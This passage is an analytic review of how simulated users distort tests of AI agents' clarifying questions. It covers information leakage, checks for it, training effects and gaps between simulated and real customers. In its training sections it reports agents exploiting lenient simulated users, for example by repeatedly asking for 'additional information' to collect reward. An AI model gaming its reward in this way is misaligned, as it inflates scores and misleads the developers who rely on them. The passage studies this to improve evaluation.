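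A difference of a quarter of a question per dialogue can matter in a test of clarification, because the missing question may be the one the task was designed to elicit. Suppose the simulated user in the top-earners test opens by asking for the ten people with the highest base salary. The agent writes the correct query without asking anything, and the verifier gives it the same mark as an agent that started from the vague request and asked two good questions. A developer who switched to a more talkative user would see a steady success rate and could easily conclude that the agent still asked well, even though it never had to ask.

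What the user discloses sometimes does change the reward. When *BizAgentBench* put everything the customer knew into the opening request, the success rate of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 43.3% to 70.0%. This disclosed much more than a stray phone number, including conditions, such as a limit on fees, that the agent might never have asked about. GPT-5.5 would probably have asked for the phone number anyway, so receiving it early saved a step without changing the outcome.

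If this explanation is right, early disclosure helps agents that wouldn't have asked and does little for those that would. This shrinks the gap between good and bad askers, which the test is meant to measure.

The overall adherence score can also hide early disclosure. When Jain and Sandhu left out the criteria about it, Qwen rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B fell from fourth to last. How well a model withheld information was almost unrelated to how well it followed its other instructions, so anyone choosing a simulated user to test clarification should check disclosure separately.

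These results come from only one agent, and the same model wrote the criteria and graded the dialogues. One of the two authors checked a sample by hand, and a comparison with logged actions shows that the judge missed some breaches. The finding about early disclosure is still fairly safe, because it would take many grading mistakes to hide a 51.5-point drop.

### What to fix and what to publish

For another team to repeat a test with a simulated user, the first team has to keep the following fixed and publish them:

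- **The exact version of the user model.** A name such as "GPT-4.1" may later refer to something else. A downloadable model is safer than a hosted one.
- **The whole prompt,** including the general guidelines, every task's brief and any step that revises the user's messages.
- **The settings and the version of the benchmark's code.** In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user without extended reasoning because their software didn't pass on the setting. Readers can take this into account only because the paper mentions it.
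- **The result of every run,** with several runs per task. Bjarnason and colleagues advise working out beforehand how many runs it would take to detect the improvement one hopes to find.
- **Results with at least one other user model.** More runs with the same user reduce the effect of chance, but they can't show whether an agent's lead depends on that user's habits.

Publishing the dialogues also helps, because readers can then check whether the simulated user kept to its role and whether the agent had to ask for anything, even after the user model is no longer available.

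If a team does all this, another team using the same simulated user should get roughly the same scores, so the second premise holds in that limited sense. It doesn't hold for a test identified only by its benchmark's name. Two teams could report τ-bench scores for GPT-5.5 that differ by many points because they used different models to play the customer.

### Why adherence is not realism

Choosing the user model with the best adherence brings a test closer to what its designer specified, but not necessarily closer to how people behave. Jain and Sandhu say that UFS measures only how closely the simulated user follows its instructions. Their simulated users most often broke the instruction to wait until asked, yet plenty of real customers begin a support call with their name and order number, and their dialogues would fail under UFS.

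*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* also found that different simulators were best at different things. It compared six simulators on 351 sessions in which real people had worked with agents on web apps, games and other projects. The simulator from SimulatorArena came closest to reproducing a reference ranking of agents. Another, built from a detailed profile of each real user, most closely resembled those users.

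Designers could bring adherence and realism closer together by first finding out how real customers behave and then writing briefs to match. If they found that a third of a company's customers give their account details before anyone asks, they could tell a third of the simulated customers to do the same. A model that followed those briefs would also be realistic in this respect.

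## When the simulated user gives away too much

Giving the agent information it didn't ask for damages a test of clarification more than any other unrealistic behavior by a simulated user. Researchers call this leakage, and the early disclosures that Jain and Sandhu counted are one example. Ghoroghchian and colleagues define leakage by comparing the simulated user with an ideal one, whose replies settle only what the agent asked about.

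Like Huo and colleagues, they split the simulated user into a matcher and a responder, and either part can reveal information the agent didn't ask for. Suppose the user wants the ten people with the highest base salary, and the agent asks, "Could you clarify what you want?" The agent hasn't asked about the number of people or the meaning of earnings. If the matcher still matches the question to the number of people, the responder says "ten". Now suppose the agent asks how many people to include, and the matcher matches the question only to that. The responder can still give away the meaning of earnings by replying, "Ten, by base salary, without bonuses."

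A responder that has read the reference query can reveal more than the user's preferences. Suppose the query sorts employees by base_salary and keeps the first ten rows. When the agent asks how many people to include, the responder might say, "Ten. Sort by base_salary from high to low and stop after ten rows." This reply also reveals that bonuses don't count and gives the agent part of the query it was supposed to work out itself.

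The formula for leakage in task success is

$$\text{Leak}_J(\pi; U) = J(\pi; U) - J(\pi; U^*)$$

π is the asker, U is the actual simulated user, U* is the ideal one, and J is the success rate. The solver and verifier stay the same throughout. Suppose an agent asks only how many people to include, and its solver never makes mistakes. With the ideal user, the agent still has to guess about bonuses, so it passes half the time. With the talkative responder it always passes, so the leakage is 50 percentage points. An agent that asks about both ambiguities always passes with either user, so its leakage is zero.

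Ghoroghchian and colleagues define leakage in recall similarly. If the matcher credits "Could you clarify what you want?" with identifying one of the two ambiguities, the agent's recall is 50% when it should be zero.

### Detecting leakage without a judge

Calculating either kind of leakage exactly would require conversations with the ideal user, which in practice means paying people to talk to the asker. A language model could read the dialogues and flag replies that reveal too much, but its mistakes would affect the result. Ghoroghchian and colleagues instead change one part of the test at a time and measure how success or recall changes. They use the word-matching program from their main experiment in place of the ideal user.

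The check on the responder compares two runs of the asker. The first uses the whole simulated user, and the second keeps the same matcher but replaces the responder's answers with the program's stored ones. If success is higher in the first run, the extra help came from what the responder wrote.

To check the matcher, they show the asker a request about a different database, while the simulated user keeps answering about the real one. An asker given a request about hospital admissions, for example, is unlikely to ask a sensible question about top earners. If the matcher keeps giving it credit, the matcher is too lenient.

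They also use two extreme askers. One asks about every ambiguity by name and requests as much detail as possible, including the exact database query. It is entitled to all the stored answers, so any success beyond what those answers allow comes from details it shouldn't have received. The other alternates "Could you clarify what you want?" and "Please elaborate." until it has no questions left, and it deserves no credit. Some other asker might extract more, so the leakage found with these two is a lower bound on the worst case.

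### What the theorem guarantees

The responder check is only an approximation, because it leaves the actual matcher in place. Writing m for the matcher and r for the responder, with stars for the ideal versions, the total leakage splits into two parts:

$$J(m,r) - J(m^*,r^*) = \underbrace{J(m,r) - J(m,r^*)}_{\text{responder check}} + \underbrace{J(m,r^*) - J(m^*,r^*)}_{\text{effect of the matcher}}$$

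Ghoroghchian and colleagues prove that the matcher's part is at most the total variation distance between conversations with the two matchers. This distance is the most that swapping the matchers can change the probability of any event. If the swap would alter at most 3 conversations in 100, the responder check is within 3 percentage points of the true leakage. With a very lenient matcher, the bound is large, so the responder check may miss most of the leakage.

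For the asker with the wrong request, they prove that its recall equals its undeserved credit plus whatever an ideal user would have credited to it by luck. The check is therefore informative only if lucky hits are rare. Applying the result to the original asker takes a further assumption, that at each turn there is a probability p of the asker choosing its question in a way that ignores the task. The recall leakage of the two askers then differs by at most

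$$2\,(1 - p^B)$$

where B is the maximum number of questions. The reasoning is that if all B turns ignore the task, both askers have the same conversation, and the chance of this is p^B. For "list the top earners", where the asker may ask four questions, p = 0.99 gives a bound of about 8 points and p = 0.9 a bound of 69 points, which is nearly useless. The guarantee is thus meaningful only for an asker that hardly looks at its task. Training can produce such askers, but for a good one the check is suggestive at best.

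All of this also depends on how well the program represents an ideal user. Its matching is crude, and a person might well answer "Could you clarify what you want?" by explaining everything.

### Two language models playing the user

Ghoroghchian and colleagues ran these checks on two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-27B. The table shows the share of ambiguities that each simulated user credited to an asker working from the wrong request.

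| Dataset | Ambiguities per request | Program | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1.7 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| EW-Bird | 2.0 | 2.9% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Ambrosia | 1.0 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 53.3% |
| AmbiQT | 1.0 | 13.1% | 9.9% | 70.9% |
| TACO | 1.1 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 49.5% |

Gemma gave far too much credit on the last three datasets. This may be partly because nearly all of their requests have a single ambiguity, so a matcher biased toward finding a match has only one to choose. On BIRD-Interact, where requests have about three ambiguities each, Gemma credited 11%.

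Empty questions worked even better. Gemma credited "Could you clarify what you want?" and "Please elaborate" with 74% of the ambiguities on Bird, 61% on EW-Bird, and 100% on two other datasets. Qwen credited them with 8% on Bird and 1% on EW-Bird.

The success rate did not reveal this problem. On AmbiQT, the same asker succeeded on 56.3% of tasks with the word-matching program, 57.7% with Qwen and 69.3% with Gemma. Anyone who compared only these figures might have chosen Gemma as the most capable user. Some of its lead could be legitimate, because a language model understands rewordings that the program misses. But rewording can't explain why Gemma credited 71% of the ambiguities to questions about a different database.

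The replies leaked less information than the matching did. Compared with stored answers, Qwen's replies changed the ordinary asker's success by −0.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the dataset.

In another experiment, Ghoroghchian and colleagues changed only whether the responder could read the reference query. The table shows how much success rose, in percentage points, when the responder could read it. An asterisk marks increases whose 95% interval excludes zero.

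| Dataset | Ordinary asker, Qwen | Ordinary asker, Gemma | Asker that requests the query, Qwen | Asker that requests the query, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 3.2 | 7.1* | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| EW-Bird | 4.0* | 3.6* | 2.8* | 4.9* |
| Ambrosia | 2.9* | 7.1* | 5.0* | 10.4* |
| AmbiQT | 0.8 | 1.8* | 1.2* | 1.3* |
| TACO | −0.2 | 1.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The ordinary asker was not told to ask for the query, yet its success rose by about seven points on two datasets with Gemma. An agent can benefit from leakage without trying to, because the responder passes on what it has read. The table may understate the problem, since parts of a hidden query could still reach the responder through notes on the task or the matcher's output.

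### Training with a helpful user

Training an agent with a simulated user rewards whichever questions get results, whether or not they deserve to. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, saw this happen when they trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions on behalf of agents in τ-bench. After each of the agent's tool calls, the small model either asks the simulated customer something or stays silent. Its reward for asking is

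$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\Big]$$

Here G is the text of the customer's hidden goal, L its length, x the conversation so far, Q the question and A the answer. P is the probability that the small model assigns to the goal. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the goal easier to predict, and zero if the agent stays silent.

The formula rewards everything the answer reveals, including what the question didn't ask for. In preliminary runs, the simulated customer had the usual instruction to reveal its information gradually, and it answered vague questions by revealing the next part of its goal. The model soon learned to keep asking whether there was any additional information. This earned high rewards but didn't carry over to harder tasks, where the model needed a precise constraint. Deng and colleagues describe this without giving figures.

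Deng and colleagues then trained with a stricter simulated customer, which answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or asks the agent to be more specific. The trained model asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. Its average success rate on the retail and airline tasks was 17.8%, compared with 15.4% without clarifying questions. They measured this gain, about four tasks out of 165, with the original, cooperative customer, so it doesn't show how the model would do with a less forthcoming one.

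Even a precise question can receive credit for unrequested information. In a published example, the model asks which payment method to use for an exchange of sneakers. The customer gives a gift card number but also repeats the whole request, including the size, colour and material of the old pair. The question received a reward of 0.65, while a needless request for confirmation received −0.05. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the gift card number. But the description of the old pair is also part of the hidden goal, so it may have contributed.

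The evidence from database tasks is more mixed. Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained their asker with the program, whose stored answers can't give away extra information. When Qwen simulated the user, responder leakage was lower after training than before on all five datasets they checked. But when Gemma simulated the user on AmbiQT, training raised the share of ambiguities credited to an asker given the wrong request from 71% to 82%, while the share credited by the program rose only from 13% to 17%. Training seems to have produced phrasings that get credit from Gemma regardless of the task, even though the asker wasn't trained with Gemma.

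They also trained an asker on final success, with Qwen as the user. Responder leakage was higher with this asker than with the one trained on precision and recall in nine of ten comparisons, but only one difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. They found no reliable difference in the comparison they had chosen in advance. These results, from a single training run for each method, are weak evidence that rewarding success teaches an asker to exploit the simulated user.

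#### An audit that found little volunteering

Pranav M R and colleagues found much less cause for concern. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user who knew the full description. They trained one assistant with a patient user, who answered every question, and another with an impatient user, who could stop at any point. In tests with patient users, the first assistant recovered 78% of the hidden details, compared with 28% for the untrained model.

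The assistants could have achieved such gains by exploiting the user, so Pranav M R and colleagues had a judge examine 667 answers to each one:

| | Trained with a patient user | Trained with an impatient user |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed details that the user volunteered | 1% | 3% |
| Revealed details that the assistant asked for by topic | 81% | 83% |
| Revealed details that the assistant asked for specifically | 18% | 15% |
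| Answers containing two or more hidden details | 31% | 20% |
| Answers that deflected the question | 5% | 15% |

They conclude that the assistants mostly learned details by asking for them. The figures for volunteered details support this, but the other rows complicate it. Asking "by topic" means naming a subject without naming the property, such as asking what is in the background when the hidden details are a blue sky and a tree. The simulated user was told to give one detail at a time, yet almost a third of its answers to the patient-trained assistant contained at least two.

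Training also appears to have encouraged broad questions. In sessions with people, the trained assistant more often asked questions such as what the background should include, whereas the untrained model asked narrower ones, such as what colour the lanterns were. Asking broad questions is a sensible way to save the user's time, since a person would probably answer a question about the background with several details. Such an answer counts as leakage only if the designer defines the ideal user as one who gives a single detail per answer.

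The audit has two weaknesses. The judge was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the same model that had played the user, so it may interpret the scope of a question the same way the simulated user did. The audit also didn't cover the untrained model, so it can't show whether training increased the share of answers with several details.

The contrast with Deng and colleagues' early runs probably comes from the instructions. The simulated user in the image task was told from the start to deflect open-ended questions, so an agent would have learned nothing by asking whether there was anything else.

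### Remedies and their costs

The experiment with the reference query shows that hiding the solution from the simulated user helps. But a user that knows less can answer fewer unexpected questions, so Huo and colleagues let their user look up parts of the reference query.

Some tasks can't be run this way. In the mathematics tasks of Zeng and colleagues, the user has to say whether the assistant's answer is right, so it has the reference answer and instructions never to reveal or hint at it. It may, however, point out a wrong step. An assistant could learn a lot from such a user by submitting repeated guesses.

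Many designers rely on an instruction alone. Ning and colleagues tell their simulated user to answer only what the agent explicitly asks. In one of their examples, the user wants to repay a friend who bought the tickets for a show. When the agent asks which friend, the user gives only the name, and the agent has to ask separately for the amount. An instruction like this is easy to add, but it prevents the user from giving away extra information only when the model follows it.

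A simulated user can also reveal hidden information by refusing to answer. If the user says, "I'd rather not discuss bonuses yet," the agent learns that bonuses matter. Zhang and colleagues therefore use short deflections that give no clue about what is hidden.

Stored answers eliminate responder leakage if each one resolves only one ambiguity. They don't prevent matching errors, and even the word-matching program credited 13% of AmbiQT's ambiguities to an asker with the wrong request. Someone also has to write an answer for every ambiguity in advance.

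Another approach is to record how much each reply gives away. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the hidden information into three to five levels of sensitivity, each with a cost. The simulated user tags every reply with the highest cost of any information it disclosed. The tags reveal leakage but don't prevent it, and they are reliable only if the model labels its own replies correctly.

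#### Disclosure that the agent has to earn

Under fixed rules, a simulated user responds to a question the same way however the agent has behaved so far. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) make what the user discloses depend on that behaviour. They test companion agents, which people talk to for emotional support, and argue that an overly cooperative simulated user rewards an agent for asking many questions rather than for making the user willing to talk.

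Their simulated user has a list of things it might say, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. What it may say depends on which of five ordered gates are open: opening, asked or natural, felt heard, felt safe, and earned deep trust. The agent never sees this state. A relevant open question opens the second gate, and accurately naming what the user feels opens the third. The agent has to keep this up for at least two consecutive exchanges to open the fourth. The last gate opens only if the agent then responds well when the user discloses a feeling, without avoiding the subject or lecturing.

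The state can also fall. If the agent judges or lectures the user, the state drops by one gate and the user becomes guarded about the subject it was starting to discuss. A bland reply returns the state to the second gate if it was higher. At "felt safe", a bland reply therefore lowers the state by more gates than a lecture does. That rule may not suit other kinds of user. Opening a gate permits a disclosure but doesn't force one, so the agent can't guarantee a disclosure by making the right sequence of moves.

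This design needs a lot of training data. Liu and colleagues had about 31,000 rated conversations from a real service, but the agent had behaved well in only 2.28% of them, so there were few examples of people opening up to a well-behaved agent. They had to generate conversations in which the same invented user talked to both good and bad agents. The English training set has about 22,000 conversations.

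They then tested 12 companion agents with several versions of the simulated user. Removing the descriptions of the gates from the training data changed the agents' ranking more than rerunning the test with a new random seed did, although individual scores did not detectably change. Prompting GPT-5.1 to play the user barely changed the ranking but raised every score. Such a user might be good enough to choose the better of two agents, but not to estimate how well either would do.

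The version Liu and colleagues released kept both the ranking and the scores stable, and its results correlated at 0.993 with a published leaderboard. But a simulated user of the same design had produced that leaderboard, so the correlation shows consistency with an earlier simulation rather than with real users.

### Users that refuse too much

A simulated user can also be so strict that it withholds what a person would gladly say. The user in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments must reply "That is irrelevant" whenever its background information doesn't answer the question. Suppose the agent asks whether a list of top earners should include people who left the company this year. That is a reasonable question, and a person would answer it or say it doesn't matter, but this user calls it irrelevant if the background information doesn't mention former employees.

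The same simulated user can reveal too much in reply to some questions and too little in reply to others. Ghoroghchian and colleagues had a script ask about each ambiguity by name, which should have drawn out every answer. On the 2,375 EW-Bird tasks that all three simulated users could complete, the success rate after these questions was 81.4% with the program, 78.9% with Qwen and 75.0% with Gemma. On this dataset, Gemma gave away a lot in reply to empty questions but was the least helpful user when the questions were exactly right.

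These errors can cancel out in the formula for leakage in task success. If a simulated user gives away the rule about bonuses in some tasks and refuses reasonable questions in others, its average leakage may be close to zero even though it behaves badly in both. To catch this, a designer has to check the two errors separately, for instance with one asker whose questions should all be refused and another whose questions should all be answered.

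Unhelpful answers also affect training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a question by how much the answer helps, and compares simulated users of different sizes. In an audit of eight ambiguous requests, a model with 7 billion parameters gave answers that matched the user's intent for all eight, while one with 3 billion did so for only one. Eight requests is a very small sample, but the agent trained with the smaller model also asked for clarification on fewer of the ambiguous requests. Useful questions received little reward when the simulated user answered them wrongly, so training gave the agent less incentive to ask.

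## How simulated users differ from people

The argument for replacing people with simulated users depends on the assumption that simulated users reveal information, withhold it and react as people do, wherever this affects the agent. The checks for leakage can't test that assumption directly because they compare the simulated user with an ideal one, while real people may answer half a question, misread it or lose patience. Two studies from 2026 tested the assumption by having people play the customers in τ-bench.

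*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares 31 models with 451 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online participants. Three people played the customer in each of τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks, producing 495 conversations with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Participants read the brief beside the chat window, ended the conversation when they thought the task was finished, and then rated the agent. The models played the same customers with the same agent.

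In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and ignored the request for an order number. When the agent later asked which order it was, the participant wasn't sure. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

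### Four kinds of behaviour and one index

The researchers compared people and models on four kinds of behaviour, mostly by counting words and phrases in the customer's messages.

| Kind of behaviour | What the researchers counted | An example of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, dashes, bare acknowledgements | GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of turns, people in 15.3% |
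| Information pattern | How many details the customer gives, and how early | GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words in its first two turns, people 32% (50 tasks) |
| Clarification | Hedging, certainty, questions to the agent | GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of turns, people in 7.3% |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of plan | GPT-4o changed its plan in 19.1% of turns, people in 8.4% |

If M is a model's figure on some measure and H is the human figure, their similarity is

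$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, for a similarity of 7. Averaging the measures within each kind of behaviour gives four scores. The User-Sim Index is the average of these four and two more, one for how closely the agent's success rates match between simulated users and people, and one for how closely their ratings of the agent match. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to the 92.7 of people compared with one another, with a score of 76.0.

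Those two totals differ by 16.7 points, but much of the difference may not affect the agent. Communication style, one of the index's six components, accounts for 42% of it, and an agent probably gets the same information from "ten" as from "Ten, please!" Information pattern and clarification, the components that matter most for testing an agent's questions, together account for about a quarter. The overall index is therefore a poor way to choose a simulated user for such a test. GPT-5-mini had the best clarification score of the 31 models, at 83.1, but its overall index, 71.5, was lower than that of several others.

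The measures are crude. The word "instead" counts as a change of plan, so a customer who wants a suitcase "in red instead" appears to be reacting to an error. The share of words in the first two turns rises whenever a conversation is short, even if the customer discloses nothing early. The comparison also uses averages across the whole group, so a model that says "please" in 15% of every customer's turns would match a human population that averages 15% because a few people say it constantly and most never do.

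The people in the comparison may also have been more orderly than real customers. The researchers used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those in which it judged that the participant had played the role and answered the survey properly. In a sample of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

*Lost in Simulation*, the other τ-bench study, also found simulated customers too polite. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 39.2% of its turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8% for people. Both averaged about 13 words per turn.

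### Success rates and calibration error

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the customer than when people did. The 14-point gap is the largest among 31 models, but with 495 human conversations, chance alone is very unlikely to explain it. The researchers say that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode" by giving complete information and cooperating when things go wrong.

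Comparing overall success rates can hide errors that cancel out. *Lost in Simulation* therefore compared success at each level of difficulty. Its researchers first ran every τ-bench shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. A task could succeed in none of the five runs, in all of them or in any number between, which gave six levels from 0% to 100%. They chose three tasks from each level, 18 in all, and had people play the customers with GPT-4o still as the agent. Their measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

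$$\text{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

Here, s is the success rate at difficulty level i with human or simulated customers, and w is the share of human attempts at that level. Suppose there are three levels with equal numbers of attempts. The agent succeeds 0%, 60% and 100% of the time with simulated customers, and 30%, 40% and 90% of the time with people. The differences are 30, 20 and 10 points, so the ECE is their average, 20 points, even though the overall success rate is 53.3% with both groups.

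In the actual study, the choice of tasks fixed the average simulated success rate at 50%. Participants in the United States averaged 45.2%, less than five points lower, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.1 points.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* includes a version of the same measure, called ECE, in its index. Success rates for two groups of people differed by 8.1 points on average, about what chance would produce with one attempt per task in each group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had an ECE of 8.1 when compared with people, but its index was only 60.3. A simulated user can therefore produce realistic success rates without talking much like a person.

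### Does simulation underestimate success on hard tasks?

*Lost in Simulation* reports that simulated customers make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Participants in the United States succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks with a 0% simulated success rate, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% simulated success rate.

The result for hard tasks partly reflects how the researchers chose them. They called a task hard if the simulated customer had failed it five times out of five. People can't score below 0%, so a single human success makes simulation look too pessimistic. Some of these tasks probably failed by chance, since a task with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

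A simple calculation gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose that people behaved exactly like the simulated customer, and that every chance of success from 0 to 1 was equally common among the tasks. For tasks that had succeeded in k of five runs, the expected success rate in new attempts would be

$$\frac{k+1}{7}$$

Tasks at the 0% level would then succeed 14% of the time with people, and those at the 60% level 57% of the time. The ECE would be 8.6 points even though people and simulated customers behaved identically.

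Under this assumption, selection explains nearly half of the 30.8-point gap on the hardest tasks and more than half of the overall ECE, but only 3 of the 21 points on the moderate tasks. The evidence that simulation overestimates success on moderate tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the finding about hard ones, although each finding rests on only three tasks. If most tasks nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, selection matters less than this calculation suggests.

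Another experiment in the study shows how unstable the difficulty levels were. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the 18 tasks, 11 moved to a different level. The researchers concluded that difficulty depends on the prompt, but under the same assumption about the tasks, about 11 would be expected to move even with the same prompt.

Selection has the opposite effect on easy tasks. When a simulated customer succeeds five times out of five, people can only match it or do worse. Researchers could avoid both distortions by labeling the tasks with one set of simulated runs and comparing people with a fresh set.

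### Dialect, age and country

*Lost in Simulation* recruited nine groups of people, eight with about 40 each and one with 22. In the United States, it compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Participants reported their own dialect. Each person played four customers, using briefs with names and personality traits removed.

| Age | Agent's success, Standard American English | Agent's success, African American Vernacular English | ECE in points, Standard American English | ECE in points, African American Vernacular English |
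|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The agent did 11.2 points better with speakers of Standard American English than with speakers of African American Vernacular English, which is the study's strongest result about groups. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Selection can't explain it, because both groups did the same tasks. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version. This happened in 39.0% of their conversations, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English.

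The study can't show that dialect itself caused the gap, because everyone in one group was White and everyone in the other was Black. Any other unmeasured difference between the groups could have contributed.

The evidence on age is weaker. Success fell with age among speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose slightly among speakers of Standard American English. But the lowest figure, 33.4%, comes from the group of 22 people and has a margin of error of about ten points. The participants in India, Nigeria and Kenya were all aged 18 to 34. The agent succeeded in 46.2% of conversations in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, differences small enough to be due to chance. The ECE was 18.9, 17.6 and 15.6 points, respectively.

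Simulation was fairly accurate for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of their conversations, almost exactly the simulated average, and their ECE of 11.7 is not far above what selection alone could produce. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the simulated average was more than ten points too high. A benchmark that reports a single simulated score hides this difference, since no one score could be right for both groups.

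The choice of user model can change the result by nearly as much. The widest gap in the study was between two versions of Claude. Across all the shop tasks, GPT-4o as the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

### People playing a part

The participants in both studies were also simulating customers. None of them owned the air purifier or was waiting for a refund. A real customer knows what they ordered and why they want to return it, but the participants had to remember these details from a paragraph someone else had written.

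This affects how to read the lower success rates with people. The researchers behind *Lost in Simulation* read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and decided who was to blame:

| Source of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

They attribute people's errors to ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance with the brief. Real customers are often unclear too. But when a participant forgets part of the brief, the attempt counts as a failure for the agent, as it does when a simulated customer forgets. Some of the gap between 63.6% and 77.8% may therefore come from participants making more role-playing mistakes than models do.

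Role-play may also hide differences that would make simulated users look worse. For example, a participant told to book a flight never decides that it costs too much. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied people who were free to leave, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulated customer the beginning of each conversation and asked it for the next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

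Real customers who didn't buy showed resistance in 25.1% of their messages, while their simulated versions showed it in 13.5%. The simulated customers weighed up the offer nearly twice as often as the real ones. On a five-step scale from resisting to deciding, the simulated customers were 0.40 steps too close to buying when the real customer didn't buy, and 0.09 steps too close when the real customer did.

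Even a perfect simulated customer would show a difference like the one between 0.40 and 0.09, which Chen treats as the main evidence that simulated customers can't lose interest as people do. This is because a simulation has no information about how the conversation will end. Suppose two conversations begin identically, and one customer then says "not now" while the other asks about the price. Any simulation would have to treat them alike, so it would seem too eager for the first and too reluctant for the second. Chen sorts cases by an outcome related to what is being compared, which is similar to the problem with the hard tasks in *Lost in Simulation*.

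The better evidence is that simulated customers were too eager in both groups. A perfect simulation would have been too eager in one group and not eager enough in the other. Telling the simulated customer that it could be uninterested or impatient cut the average error to a fifth but left the difference between the groups almost unchanged. Chen sees the remaining difference as a failure of prompting, but we would also expect it from a more accurate simulation that can't see the future.

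### Why a better assistant can make a worse user

Companies train assistants to give complete, well-organised answers and to go along with reasonable suggestions. Real users often type as little as possible, leave things out and insist on what they came for. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) showed in *Flipping the Dialogue* that an assistant model told to play a user can keep its assistant habits.

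In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. Someone who wanted to know the answer would be unlikely to give it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, did so in 61% of cases. GPT-4o mini, which is weaker as an assistant, did so in 20%. In another test, the assistant suggested changing the subject. GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 89%.

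A simulated user that reverts to acting as an assistant could spoil a test of clarification, because it may solve the task itself when the agent asks for help. One that tends to agree could also spoil the test, because it may accept the agent's wrong interpretation of an ambiguous term such as "top earners".

Simulated users can also behave unrealistically because they know too much. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examined how users respond when an assistant challenges an opinion they have stated. One GPT-based simulated user mostly disputed the assistant's factual errors, whether or not they contradicted the user's opinion. It even corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Another GPT-based simulated user and two based on Claude behaved more like real users.

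A better assistant can make a better or a worse simulated user. In the τ-bench comparison with 451 people, the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4 also scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. General ability helps a model follow a complicated brief, but training it to be a good assistant can make it behave less like a customer, and either effect may be larger.

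### Training models on what users write

Naous and colleagues responded by training a small model, UserLM, to write the user's side of a conversation. They had GPT-4o summarise what the person wanted in each of about 384,000 conversations with ChatGPT. They then used this summary and the conversation so far to train UserLM to predict the person's next message and when the person would end the conversation. They got better results starting from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant.

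UserLM answered its own multiple-choice question in only 6% of cases. It was also far better at predicting when a real user would end the conversation. GPT-4o scored 57.4% on mathematics and programming problems when UserLM played the user, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did.

Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but their experiment can't show that because no people attempted the same tasks. UserLM also conveyed only about three quarters of the information in the task and often invented requirements, such as a name for the function the assistant was writing. An assistant can score lower because its user is realistically vague or because its user has left out something essential, and the score doesn't distinguish these causes.

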